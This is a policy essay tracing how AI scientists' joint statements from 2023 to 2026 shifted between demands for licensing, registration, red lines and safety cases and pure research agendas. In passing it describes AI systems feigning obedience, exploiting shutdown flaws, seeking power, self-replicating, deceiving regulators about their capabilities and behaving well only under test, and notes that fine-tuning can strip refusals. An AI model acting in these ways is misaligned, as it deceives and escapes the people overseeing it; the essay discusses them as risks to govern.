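# From governance demands to technical research agendas in scientists' documents on AI risk, 2023–2025

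## The documents, their authors and the terms they use

Since October 2023, a fairly small group of prominent AI scientists, from China as well as North America and Europe, have put their names to a series of joint documents about the risks of advanced AI. In some, they ask governments to make binding rules, while in others they list scientific problems that need work and funding and leave rule-making to others.

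In May 2024 the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper by 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The authors were worried about the direction of frontier AI, the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had already made this demand in the first version of the paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author, summed up the paper in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

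By May 2025 Russell was one of eight people on the planning committee for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the research they thought most useful for making AI trustworthy, covering only technical work and "excluding AI policy research". They did not argue against licensing, which was outside their subject.

Most of the committee that steered the Singapore text had called for regulation in the *Science* paper the year before. Six of its eight members (Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Tegan Maharaj) co-wrote that paper, as did Sören Mindermann, who helped coordinate the writing in Singapore, and Jeff Clune, who contributed. A smaller share of those who wrote the *Science* paper worked on the Singapore text. Nobody else from the paper is on the Singapore list of contributors, and both Hinton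 and Yao are absent.

Two shorter appeals had come first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

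### Four families of document

- October 2023 and May 2024: the paper by Bengio, Hinton and 22 others, then its revision in *Science*.
- October 2023 to April 2026: five joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists.
- May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026: the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence with government backing, first in an interim version and then in two full editions.
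- May 2025 and July 2026: the Singapore Consensus, in two editions.

The October 2023 paper's authors wrote on their own behalf, and it names no convening body. Most are computer scientists, but they also include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. According to a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley (*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, 2023), the paper came out on 24 October and was addressed to the authors' own governments and the leading AI labs. It appeared about a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

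In one half of the paper, the authors list research problems, such as how to oversee a system that can exploit weak tests, how to look inside a model, and how to detect hazardous capabilities early. In the other half, they tell governments what to require of developers. So these scientists were drawing up research agendas alongside their demands from the start. In May 2025, they first published a research agenda without such demands.

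IDAIS began in the same month as the paper. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates it to 18–20 October. Further dialogues followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026). The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. Most signatories are scientists, but governance experts and a few public figures also sign, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed in Venice. The signatories address states and AI developers, sometimes in person. In Beijing the scientists agreed on a statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second.

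Diplomats call this kind of meeting track II, meaning that participants may have links to their governments but speak in a personal capacity. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, gives two reasons to hold such meetings. They might spread concern and understanding among people who matter to AI in different countries, and they might be a step towards deeper cooperation between states. Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is a reasonable clue to what the people running IDAIS wanted to achieve.

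The third family began at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio chairs the work. The group of experts has grown with each edition, from 75 for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) to 96 for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and over 100 for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers make the final decisions about content. They aim to give policymakers evidence for their decisions, but do not advise them on what to decide. The January 2025 edition "does not recommend specific policies", and the editions before and after it contain similar sentences.

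The interim version appeared in May 2024, the same month as the *Science* paper. Bengio declined to comment on policy options as chair of the interim version, but demanded readiness to license as first author of the *Science* paper. Six of his co-authors on that paper also worked on the January 2025 edition: Hinton, Russell, Song, Yao and Zhang as senior advisers, and Mindermann as scientific lead.

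The Singapore Consensus grew out of a conference held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government safety institutes. The text followed on 8 May, according to a notice from the country's safety institute (Singapore AISI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). Two of the five writing coordinators came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Another was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, the hosts described their core objective as a practical, shared research agenda. The organisers' page, Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists policymakers, scientists,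 industry and the public as the intended readers.

A year later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) excluded policy research from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and called it "not a policy document". They presented it as a research agenda to complement the evidence in the International AI Safety Report. Yao had joined the committee by then.

Officials also took part in both families of documents. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in Venice in September 2024 and was a contributor in Singapore seven months later. The *Consensus Statement* demands that frontier developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines.

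### Demands and agendas

A *governance demand* is a request for a rule that binds a government or a company to do something, such as register a model or prove it safe. A *technical research agenda* is a list of scientific problems that, in its authors' view, deserve work and funding. It binds no one. Five terms come up again and again in the demands:

- *Registration*: a duty to tell a government about advanced models or large training runs.
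- *Licensing*: a rule that nobody may develop or release a system without government permission.
- *Safety case*: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system's risks stay within stated limits.
- *Red line*: a capability or behaviour that no AI system may have or show.
- *If-then commitment*: a company's promise to take a named safety measure if a named capability appears.

These four measures differ mainly in how much control they take from the developer. Registration informs a government about a model, but the developer can keep building it. Licensing requires the developer to wait for approval. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, where otherwise a regulator would have to argue that it is dangerous. If-then commitments leave the decision with the company, and the October 2023 paper proposed them as a stopgap until regulations were complete.

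The same term can be used differently in the two kinds of text. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, a red line is a prohibition. For instance, one line rules out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly agree to it and help. Song and colleagues instead list "developing technical 'red lines'" among the tasks for future research on testing. Finding the phrase in both texts is therefore not enough to show that the demand carried over from one to the other.

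### Three questions for reading a text

Vocabulary is therefore a weak guide. Three questions work better for any passage: whom the authors ask to act, whether the request, if granted, would bind those asked, and what happens to anyone who does not comply. The condition "if granted" is needed because none of these documents has legal force. They are requests, and their influence comes from the people who sign them.

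The Beijing statement calls for governments to set up domestic registration and to align their rules with common standards, which would bind developers and, through an agreement, the states themselves. It also proposes that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit finds that their rules do not meet the standards.

The October 2023 paper combines demands for binding rules with appeals for voluntary action. It calls on regulators to require registration of frontier systems. It also calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but proposes no duty to do so and no penalty for falling short. Because one document can contain both kinds of request, it is safer to classify each request separately than to classify whole documents.

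The Singapore Consensus sets out work mainly for researchers and research funders. Funders can ignore its priorities without breaking a rule or facing a penalty. The Statement on AI Risk calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but doesn't say who should act on it.

### Retreat, common ground or division of labour

People who had asked for readiness to license in 2024 published a list of research problems in 2025. One possible reason is that governments lost interest in regulation, and the scientists noticed and stopped asking for it. If so, demands for binding rules should become less common in everything these scientists signed after that change, not just in the Singapore document.

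Or the omission may have been a deliberate search for common ground. Competing companies and countries might agree on research even where they would never agree on rules, and Song and colleagues emphasise "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that rivals gain from sharing. Guest and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023. They wrote that organisers could have participants work together where agreement is possible, for example on technical questions of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), even if relations between the US and China are a harder subject. They also thought Singapore a suitably neutral place to meet. But their guide also lists licensing of cutting-edge training runs among the topics a dialogue might usefully discuss, and in Beijing Chinese and Western scientists did agree on binding rules. A general wish for agreement therefore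 cannot be the whole reason for leaving policy out, unless the particular people meeting in Singapore could not agree on it.

The remaining explanation is that scientists use different kinds of document for different purposes, so the same person reviews the evidence in one text, proposes research in a second and demands laws in a third. Bengio talked in roughly these terms about the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which makes no specific recommendations. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the AI news publication Transformer, he said that the speed of AI progress "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". If this explanation is right, the demands should continue in other documents but not appear in the research agendas. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a later announcement from the institute that Zhang founded, gives this some support. It records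 that the signatories at the London dialogue in April 2026 asked for rules on testing and delayed release in the form of "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

These explanations are compatible. A scientist might keep demanding laws through IDAIS and still prefer to spend a conference on research when political conditions are unfavorable.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms (2025)* responds to the January 2025 report from the perspective of system safety, a discipline that has dealt with the hazards of software-based systems for decades. It argues that the technical framing of AI safety itself frustrates policy, because that framing treats non-technical factors as something to add on afterwards. If that is right, a research agenda that leaves out policy can itself hinder policy. Song and colleagues partly agree, writing that technical solutions are necessary for the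 overall safety of AI but not sufficient.

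## Registration, red lines and readiness to license, October 2023 to March 2024

The October 2023 paper contains a research agenda because, Bengio and colleagues wrote, nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe, or even how to test it properly, if someone built it then. They added a list of demands because, even if researchers solved those problems, governments would still lack the institutions to make companies apply the solutions.

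### Five research problems and a third of the budget

The authors named five areas in which they wanted research breakthroughs:

- *Oversight and honesty*: more capable systems are better at exploiting weak oversight and weak tests, for example by producing answers that are false but convincing.
- *Robustness*: systems behave unpredictably in new situations, or when someone gives them inputs designed to mislead.
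- *Interpretability*: developers cannot see how a large model reaches its decisions, so they can only test it by trial and error.
- *Risk evaluation*: some abilities come to light only during training or well after release, so developers and regulators need tests that find the hazardous ones earlier.
- *Emerging challenges*: future systems may fail in ways that researchers had so far seen only in theoretical models, for instance by learning to feign obedience or to exploit flaws in a shutdown mechanism.

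They thought greater capability alone was unlikely to solve some of these problems, which helps explain why they wanted at least a third of AI research budgets set aside for safety and ethical use. They called this share comparable to spending on capabilities, which is only loosely true, since it leaves up to twice as much for everything else. They also didn't explain how to tell safety research from ordinary product work. Making a model more robust also makes it a better product, so a company could probably get some way towards a third by relabelling existing work.

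### What governments should require

Bengio and colleagues wanted rules in proportion to the risk. They asked governments to spare academic research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy, and to give the closest scrutiny to frontier systems, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers.

For these systems, they first listed four ways for governments to get information: registration of models, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They gave little detail on any of them, but the four cover each other's gaps. If a company leaves a model off the register, its staff will still know about it, and a regulator who monitors the computing centre may notice the training run. Incident reports describe what a model does after release, which may include behaviour that nobody saw in testing.

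The idea of a register had come partly from one of the co-authors, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Three months earlier, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) had argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that the public could not see who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI. They proposed a simple registration process to gather basic information as a first step.

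"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also called for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, so that they could check for dangerous capabilities such as self-copying without human help, breaking into computer systems, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. This demand depends heavily on the research half of the paper. Regulators can find a dangerous ability only if someone has built a reliable test for it, and the paper had just said that the existing tests were not good enough.

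For systems with hazardous capabilities, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called for national and international safety standards that depend on what a model can do. It also called for developers and owners of frontier AI to be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This is a fairly mild form of liability, because the paper also says that frontier models develop abilities nobody foresees, and a company could use that as a defense when such an ability causes harm. The standard would work better if developers also had to look for hazards, since a company that skipped the required tests could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

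The paper called on the major AI companies to make if-then commitments until laws were in place. These would be tied to specific "red-line capabilities" and open to outside scrutiny. A red line in this sense is milder than a ban, because the company decides what happens when a model reaches it. The British government, about to host the Bletchley summit, favoured much the same arrangement, which it called "responsible capability scaling". Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described companies that set risk thresholds in advance, commit to a mitigation at each one, and stand ready to pause if the mitigation is not in place. The call for if-then commitments was probably the easiest of the paper's demands for governments to take up, because it needed no legislation.

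### Readiness to license

The paper reserved its toughest measures for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that could circumvent human control. It said governments "must be prepared to license their development". They should also be ready to halt work on a system that shows worrying abilities, to limit who can get access to it, and to make developers protect it against hackers working for a state. All of this would apply "until adequate protections are ready".

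Even if governments had accepted the demand in full, no company would have needed a licence immediately. A government could have complied by passing a law that allows a regulator to issue licences and hiring people able to judge applications, years before anyone had to apply. The paper also set an end point, but did not define "adequate protections". Nor did it specify who decides that a system has become exceptionally capable, or by what test. This is a weakness, because a government could call itself prepared and never decide that a system was capable enough to require a licence.

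Journalists tended to drop the qualification "be prepared to". TIME reported that the paper recommended requiring companies to seek a licence before developing such models. *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, published by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, listed the main items in the paper's policy supplement as whistleblower protection, licensing and a registry, and powers for regulators to audit AI development and pause it if needed. That list also omits the phrase, but it is a one-sentence summary, and the paper's own wording is better evidence of what the 24 signatories agreed to.

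### The Ditchley Park statement

At the end of October, a week after the paper, the participants in the first IDAIS dialogue released a joint statement. Six of its 19 signatories (Bengio, Yao, Russell, Song, Hadfield and Ya-Qin Zhang) had also co-written the paper. The statement is named after either Ditchley Park or nearby Oxford; one public database of AI policy documents lists IDAIS (2023) as the *IDAIS-Oxford Statement*.

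The signatories went further than the October paper on registration. They wanted it to be mandatory for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives", according to the full text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Once a developer has published a model, anyone can download, alter and run it, and a government learns nothing about those people from the developer's own entry in a register. The signatories also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety.

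Developers would have to share risk assessments and risk-management policies with the authorities, along with predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. A wrong prediction would show that the developer doesn't understand its model well, even if the model passes the test.

The signatories next asked governments to define red lines, but proposed none themselves. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, "including all copies". The register would also help here, since a regulator cannot order the shutdown of copies it does not know about. But some people would surely keep unregistered copies of an open model. The signatories asked governments to cooperate on building and preserving the capacity to shut systems down, but did not explain how anyone would shut down a copy on a private machine.

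They also asked for something very close to licensing, though they never used the word. They said that before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Chinese version adds that developers must do this to obtain the regulators' approval, which would in effect be a licence. Russell evidently read it that way. He said in the announcement that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

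On this point, the Ditchley statement is stronger than the better-known paper. The paper called for governments to be ready to require permission for exceptionally capable systems in the future, whereas the Ditchley statement recommended a duty to satisfy regulators and did not postpone it. Six people signed both within about a week, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference. Each text probably records what its own signatories would accept.

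The Ditchley signatories repeated the request for a third of research spending but dropped "ethical use". They asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI research and development to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. As in the paper, the companies' commitment would be voluntary.

### The Bletchley summit

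Both texts came out in the days before the summit of 1–2 November. FAR.AI, the non-profit that ran the Ditchley Park meeting, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that one purpose of the meeting was to inform intergovernmental processes. Russell told TIME that the October paper differed from earlier open letters because governments now accepted that the risks were real. The paper was an answer to governments that, he said, "are asking the AI community, 'What is to be done?'"

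There was also little law to build on. TIME reported that week that China was furthest ahead, with rules for chatbots in force since August. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the White House had voluntary commitments from 15 companies, but Congress was a long way from passing anything. Meanwhile, Hadfield warned in The Guardian's *Reckless use of AI will put society and lives at risk* (2023) that companies would build models many times more powerful than existing ones over the next 18 months. Bengio and his co-authors compared AI with climate change, which the world had taken decades to acknowledge, and thought that decades could be too long for AI.

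TIME pointed out that the demands closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May, but the group making them was new. In a comment posted with the text of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one co-author called it the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, apart from pausing AI, and stressed that nobody from industry had taken part. The claim about industry is slightly too strong, because co-author Pieter Abbeel was president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant. Abbeel had not signed the earlier open letters and told TIME that he preferred this paper's cautiously optimistic tone.

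The summit produced a much looser agreement. On the first day, the countries present adopted the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as recognising a shared view of the opportunities and risks and the need for collaborative action on frontier AI safety. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with ten technology companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants, though Chinese scientists had just signed the Ditchley statement, which demanded that developers satisfy regulators before release.

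Bengio was also at Bletchley. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that he repeated his call for licensing advanced models and that he had been chosen to lead the review that became the International AI Safety Report. He took on the neutral job and kept calling for licensing in the same week, so he seems to have seen the two as separate tasks from the beginning.

### Would licensing protect the companies in the lead?

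The main objection was that licensing would help the largest AI companies, which can pay for lawyers and testing much more easily than newcomers can. Some of the suspicion arose because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged Congress to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted by Brookings, a Washington think tank. One critical essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, had the subtitle "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents".

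Researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) that licensing might not be feasible, because it needs a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who must apply, and standards for testing before release, all of which would take months or years to set up. At worst, it might make the public less safe by burdening poorer organisations, impeding useful safety research and concentrating the market in a few rich companies. They thought many of these concerns also applied to registration, disclosure and auditing, which made up much of what the scientists had asked for.

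Bengio told TIME that the point about large companies was a "completely false argument". He said that the burden would fall only on companies developing the largest and most capable models, and that the real danger was that such companies would influence and weaken the legislation. Russell called the idea that big companies were cynically using regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He argued that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants open every year.

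Bengio's reply works for the October paper, which explicitly asked governments to regulate small models lightly. It is weaker for a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time, which would face the full regulatory burden before it had the income of an established rival. The reply also doesn't fit the Ditchley statement, which Bengio had signed too. Under that proposal, a start-up that adapts a powerful open-source model is running a "derivative" and would have to register, however small it was. Registering is much less burdensome than getting a licence, but the requirement would extend well beyond the few largest developers.

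Russell's comparison with restaurants is weaker, because a café is cheap to open and a city has room for thousands of them. We can't infer much from restaurants about whether a licence would deter the fifth or sixth company that can afford a billion-dollar training run.

Neither of them addressed feasibility in those remarks, though the paper's wording partly does. It calls for readiness to license, and if a licensing system takes years to build, that is a reason to start before anyone needs it. Governments can also end up restricting models without having prepared. In June 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US administration restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back a release, which amounted to "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

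Other critics thought the scientists had the wrong priorities. During the summit, a group of civil society organisations and AI experts signed the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), which urged governments to prioritise well-established harms that already affect people's rights and daily lives, instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. The October paper had already said that present and future harms often have similar mechanisms and solutions, so governments need not choose between them. That is plausible for liability or incident reporting, but it is harder to see how licensing exceptionally capable future systems would help someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

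### Five red lines and a way to enforce them

On 10–11 March 2024 the second IDAIS dialogue met in Beijing and supplied the red lines that the Ditchley signatories had left blank. Hinton, who had not signed at Ditchley, signed this time. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories, among them Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and officials from the British government. In the statement, IDAIS participants proposed that no AI system should cross any of five lines, and they described the list as a first version to build on:

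- *Autonomous replication or improvement*: no system should have the power to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- *Power seeking*: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- *Assisting weapon development*: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
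- *Cyberattacks*: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception*: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception supports the other four, because a regulator testing a model for those needs to know that it isn't hiding what it can do. The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a model could break them before doing any harm. The rule on power seeking forbids actions, so a regulator might have to wait for the system to act. People could also argue for years about the words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". The signatories saw this difficulty and called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing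 one, so this governance demand, too, depended on unfinished research.

They proposed to enforce the lines in several steps. Governments would start at once with domestic registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training begins, but learns what it can do only during or after training. Registering training runs by computing power could therefore alert a government to a dangerous project while there was still time to intervene. The Ditchley signatories had wanted registration for visibility, while those in Beijing also wanted it to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

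Each country's regulators would then adopt the common standards, and the country's continued access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its regulations. The national regulator would oversee companies. The October paper had already cited a proposal for international certification of whole jurisdictions. The approach is attractive because lax rules would hurt a country's own exporters, giving them a reason to lobby for stricter ones.

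The signatories believed that this would effectively prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that breaches a red line. That seems too hopeful. They did not say who would run the audit, or whether a country that failed would lose only its trade in AI or other trade too. The threat would work best on small countries that depend on exports. The United States and China have enormous domestic markets, and other countries would hurt their own economies by shutting either of them out. A state that builds a dangerous system for its own army, with no plan to sell it, would not need market access for it. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions and agreements with enforcement mechanisms to govern the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), which might cover such a case, but the signatories gave no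 details.

According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account of the event, the Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The account mentions no promise by any official to act.

The Beijing signatories also renewed the call for developers and government funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They wrote that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

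## Mandatory safety cases, May to September 2024

On 20 May 2024, the day before a second AI safety summit opened in Seoul, Bengio and colleagues published the revised version of their paper in *Science*. They thought governments had done too little since Bletchley. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, said it was time to "go from vague proposals to concrete commitments" (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*).

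The October 2023 document had mostly just named the measures it called for. The new one explained how some of them would work and asked much more of developers.

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Frontier systems in development | Key information on frontier systems and their datasets, throughout their life cycle |
| Outside access | Regulators can test advanced systems before deployment | External auditors get on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of development |
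| Start of strict rules | Safety standards depend on what a model can do | Requirements also take effect automatically at capability milestones |
| Proof of safety | No mention of safety cases | Developers of frontier AI must make a safety case |
| Liability | Harms that developers could have foreseen and prevented | Also covers foreseeable harm from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the developer cannot predict |
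| Licensing | Governments must be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems | The same |
| Research budgets | At least a third for safety and ethical use | The same |

The new liability wording closes most of the October paper's loophole for unforeseen harms. Releasing a powerful system without being able to predict its behavior may now itself be grounds for liability.

Licensing, the toughest measure in the paper, remained a power for governments to prepare and perhaps use later. The new duties would reach developers sooner. The largest of these is the safety case. One version of the 2023 text already has a clause about putting the onus on companies to show that their plans keep risks acceptably low, and the *Science* paper expands that clause into a full passage.

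### Rules that take effect automatically

Legislatures are slow, so if they wait for a dangerous capability to appear before writing a law, the law will probably come too late. But to pass it years ahead, they have to win over people who doubt the capability will ever appear. Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments settle the requirements early and tie them to capability milestones, so that strict rules would apply without a new vote if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed.

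Legislators could support such a law whether they expect AI to match human experts in three years or in fifty, because those who expect fifty would also expect the strict part to go unused for decades.

The mechanism resembles the if-then commitments that companies had been asked to make in October, but a company can't rewrite a statute when it becomes inconvenient, as it can its own commitment. Voluntary commitments do sometimes work as intended. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its internal framework, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had set the threshold and judged the evidence itself, whereas under the 2024 proposal governments would set the thresholds.

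An automatic rule works only if somebody notices that a model has reached the milestone, and the paper acknowledged that this was a problem. Existing tests could sometimes show that a model had a dangerous capability, but they could not reliably show that it lacked one, because a model that failed a task in one setting might manage it in a slightly different one or after further training. The paper concluded that any decision that depends on a system staying short of a red line needs a large safety margin. A developer who wants to avoid triggering the strict rules also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

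Giving auditors access would help with both. With on-site access, auditors work at the company's premises, so the company need not send its most valuable files to anyone. White-box access lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Fine-tuning access lets them train the model further. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, so an auditor who can only ask questions may see the refusal and miss the information the model could otherwise provide. With some extra training, the auditor can often remove the refusal and uncover that information.

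The paper called for this access to begin at the start of development, so that governments would not settle for a company's report on its own tests shortly before release. By then the company has paid for development and may have announced a release date, so an auditor who finds a serious problem is in a weak position.

OpenAI has since started a voluntary version, a pilot described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols include a secure on-site environment and a procedure for disputes. The pilot is close to what the scientists had in mind in 2024, except that they wanted regulators to require such assessments of every frontier developer.

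### How a safety case works

Britain formally introduced the safety case in its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries with dangerous products adopted it later. A developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes safety cases from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. A framework is a policy for the whole organisation, while a safety case assesses one system, and a developer can use it to explain how that system complies with the framework.

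The procedure in the *Science* paper has roughly six steps. Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at programming:

1. *Hazards*: the developer lists the ways in which the system could cause serious harm. One might be that a criminal uses it to break into the network of a power company.
2. *Mitigations*: the developer describes what it has done about each hazard, for example a filter that blocks requests for attack code.
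3. *Falsifiable claims*: the developer makes claims that evidence could prove wrong. "The model is safe" is too vague for that. "Novices who work with the model for two weeks cannot break into a realistic copy of a power company's network" is specific enough, because somebody can run the experiment.
4. *Evidence*: the developer supports each claim with test results and other evidence, models what could happen after release, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the system will not cross a red line.
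5. *Independent review*: the government, which has already set the limit on acceptable risk, employs experts and outside auditors to examine the case and run tests of their own.
6. *Liability*: if a claim turns out to be false, the government holds the developer liable.

A safety case differs from a set of test results because it includes an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the example, the company would have to explain why two weeks is long enough, and why novices are the right people to test when experienced criminals can use the model too. A reviewer can challenge each explanation separately.

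*Safety Cases* (2024), published two months before the *Science* paper, sorts the possible arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause harm even though it could, or that people may defer to a credible AI adviser that vouches for it. Inability is the easiest to test, but the argument weakens as the model improves.

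### What moving the burden of proof changes

Bengio and colleagues wrote that society could not treat powerful frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". A poorly understood system goes on sale if a regulator has to prove it dangerous, but stays in the laboratory if the developer has to prove it safe. The burden of proof matters less where good tests exist, because the tests usually settle the question. Tests for frontier AI were poor, so the burden of proof would often decide whether a system was released.

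The authors also had a practical reason. They doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate these systems, whereas developers already knew their own systems in depth. According to the University of Oxford announcement, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

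Governments would still need a lot of expertise, even if they no longer had to find every hazard themselves. A company that writes its own safety case wants to reach a particular conclusion, so the regulator needs people who know enough to find the flaws in it. A small agency would struggle to do that against a company with hundreds of specialists. The paper did call for far more funding for oversight bodies than almost any government was planning.

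They also thought that safety cases were politically viable even while people disagreed about how advanced AI would become, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. Someone who expects AI to stay fairly weak should therefore expect safety cases to take little work. This argument addresses disagreement about timelines well, but it is much less persuasive to people who expect very capable systems soon and believe they will be harmless. These people would see safety cases as a burdensome demand for proof about a danger they don't believe exists, and some of the people running AI companies are close to this view.

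### Research for safe AI and research for governing it

In the *Science* paper the authors also rearranged their research agenda. They kept one group of problems on which researchers need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI. Most of these were on the October list. They now put a separate group beside it, made up of the tools that governments would need for regulation or for limiting the damage when safety and regulation fail:

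- *Evaluation of dangerous capabilities*: methods to find out what a model can do, and ideally to predict it before training.
- *Evaluation of alignment*: methods to assess whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous capability. Watching its behaviour may not be enough, because a model could behave well only while people are testing it.
- *Risk assessment*: ways to estimate what a model would do to a whole society, with its many weak points, as well as in a laboratory.
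- *Resilience*: tools to detect and resist attacks that people carry out with AI, such as cyberattacks, biological attacks or large influence campaigns.

Reviewers of a safety case would rely on nearly everything in this group, so this duty depended on unfinished research, as did the earlier demands for testing. Little of that research existed yet. According to the University of Oxford, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

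Bengio and colleagues warned that until researchers solve the problems that need breakthroughs, a developer must either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind competitors willing to take that risk. If safety remained too difficult, they wrote, "extreme governance measures" would be necessary to stop companies from cutting corners. They did not specify these measures. Since they already wanted governments to have the power to license and halt development, they presumably meant something harsher, such as a long ban on building certain systems.

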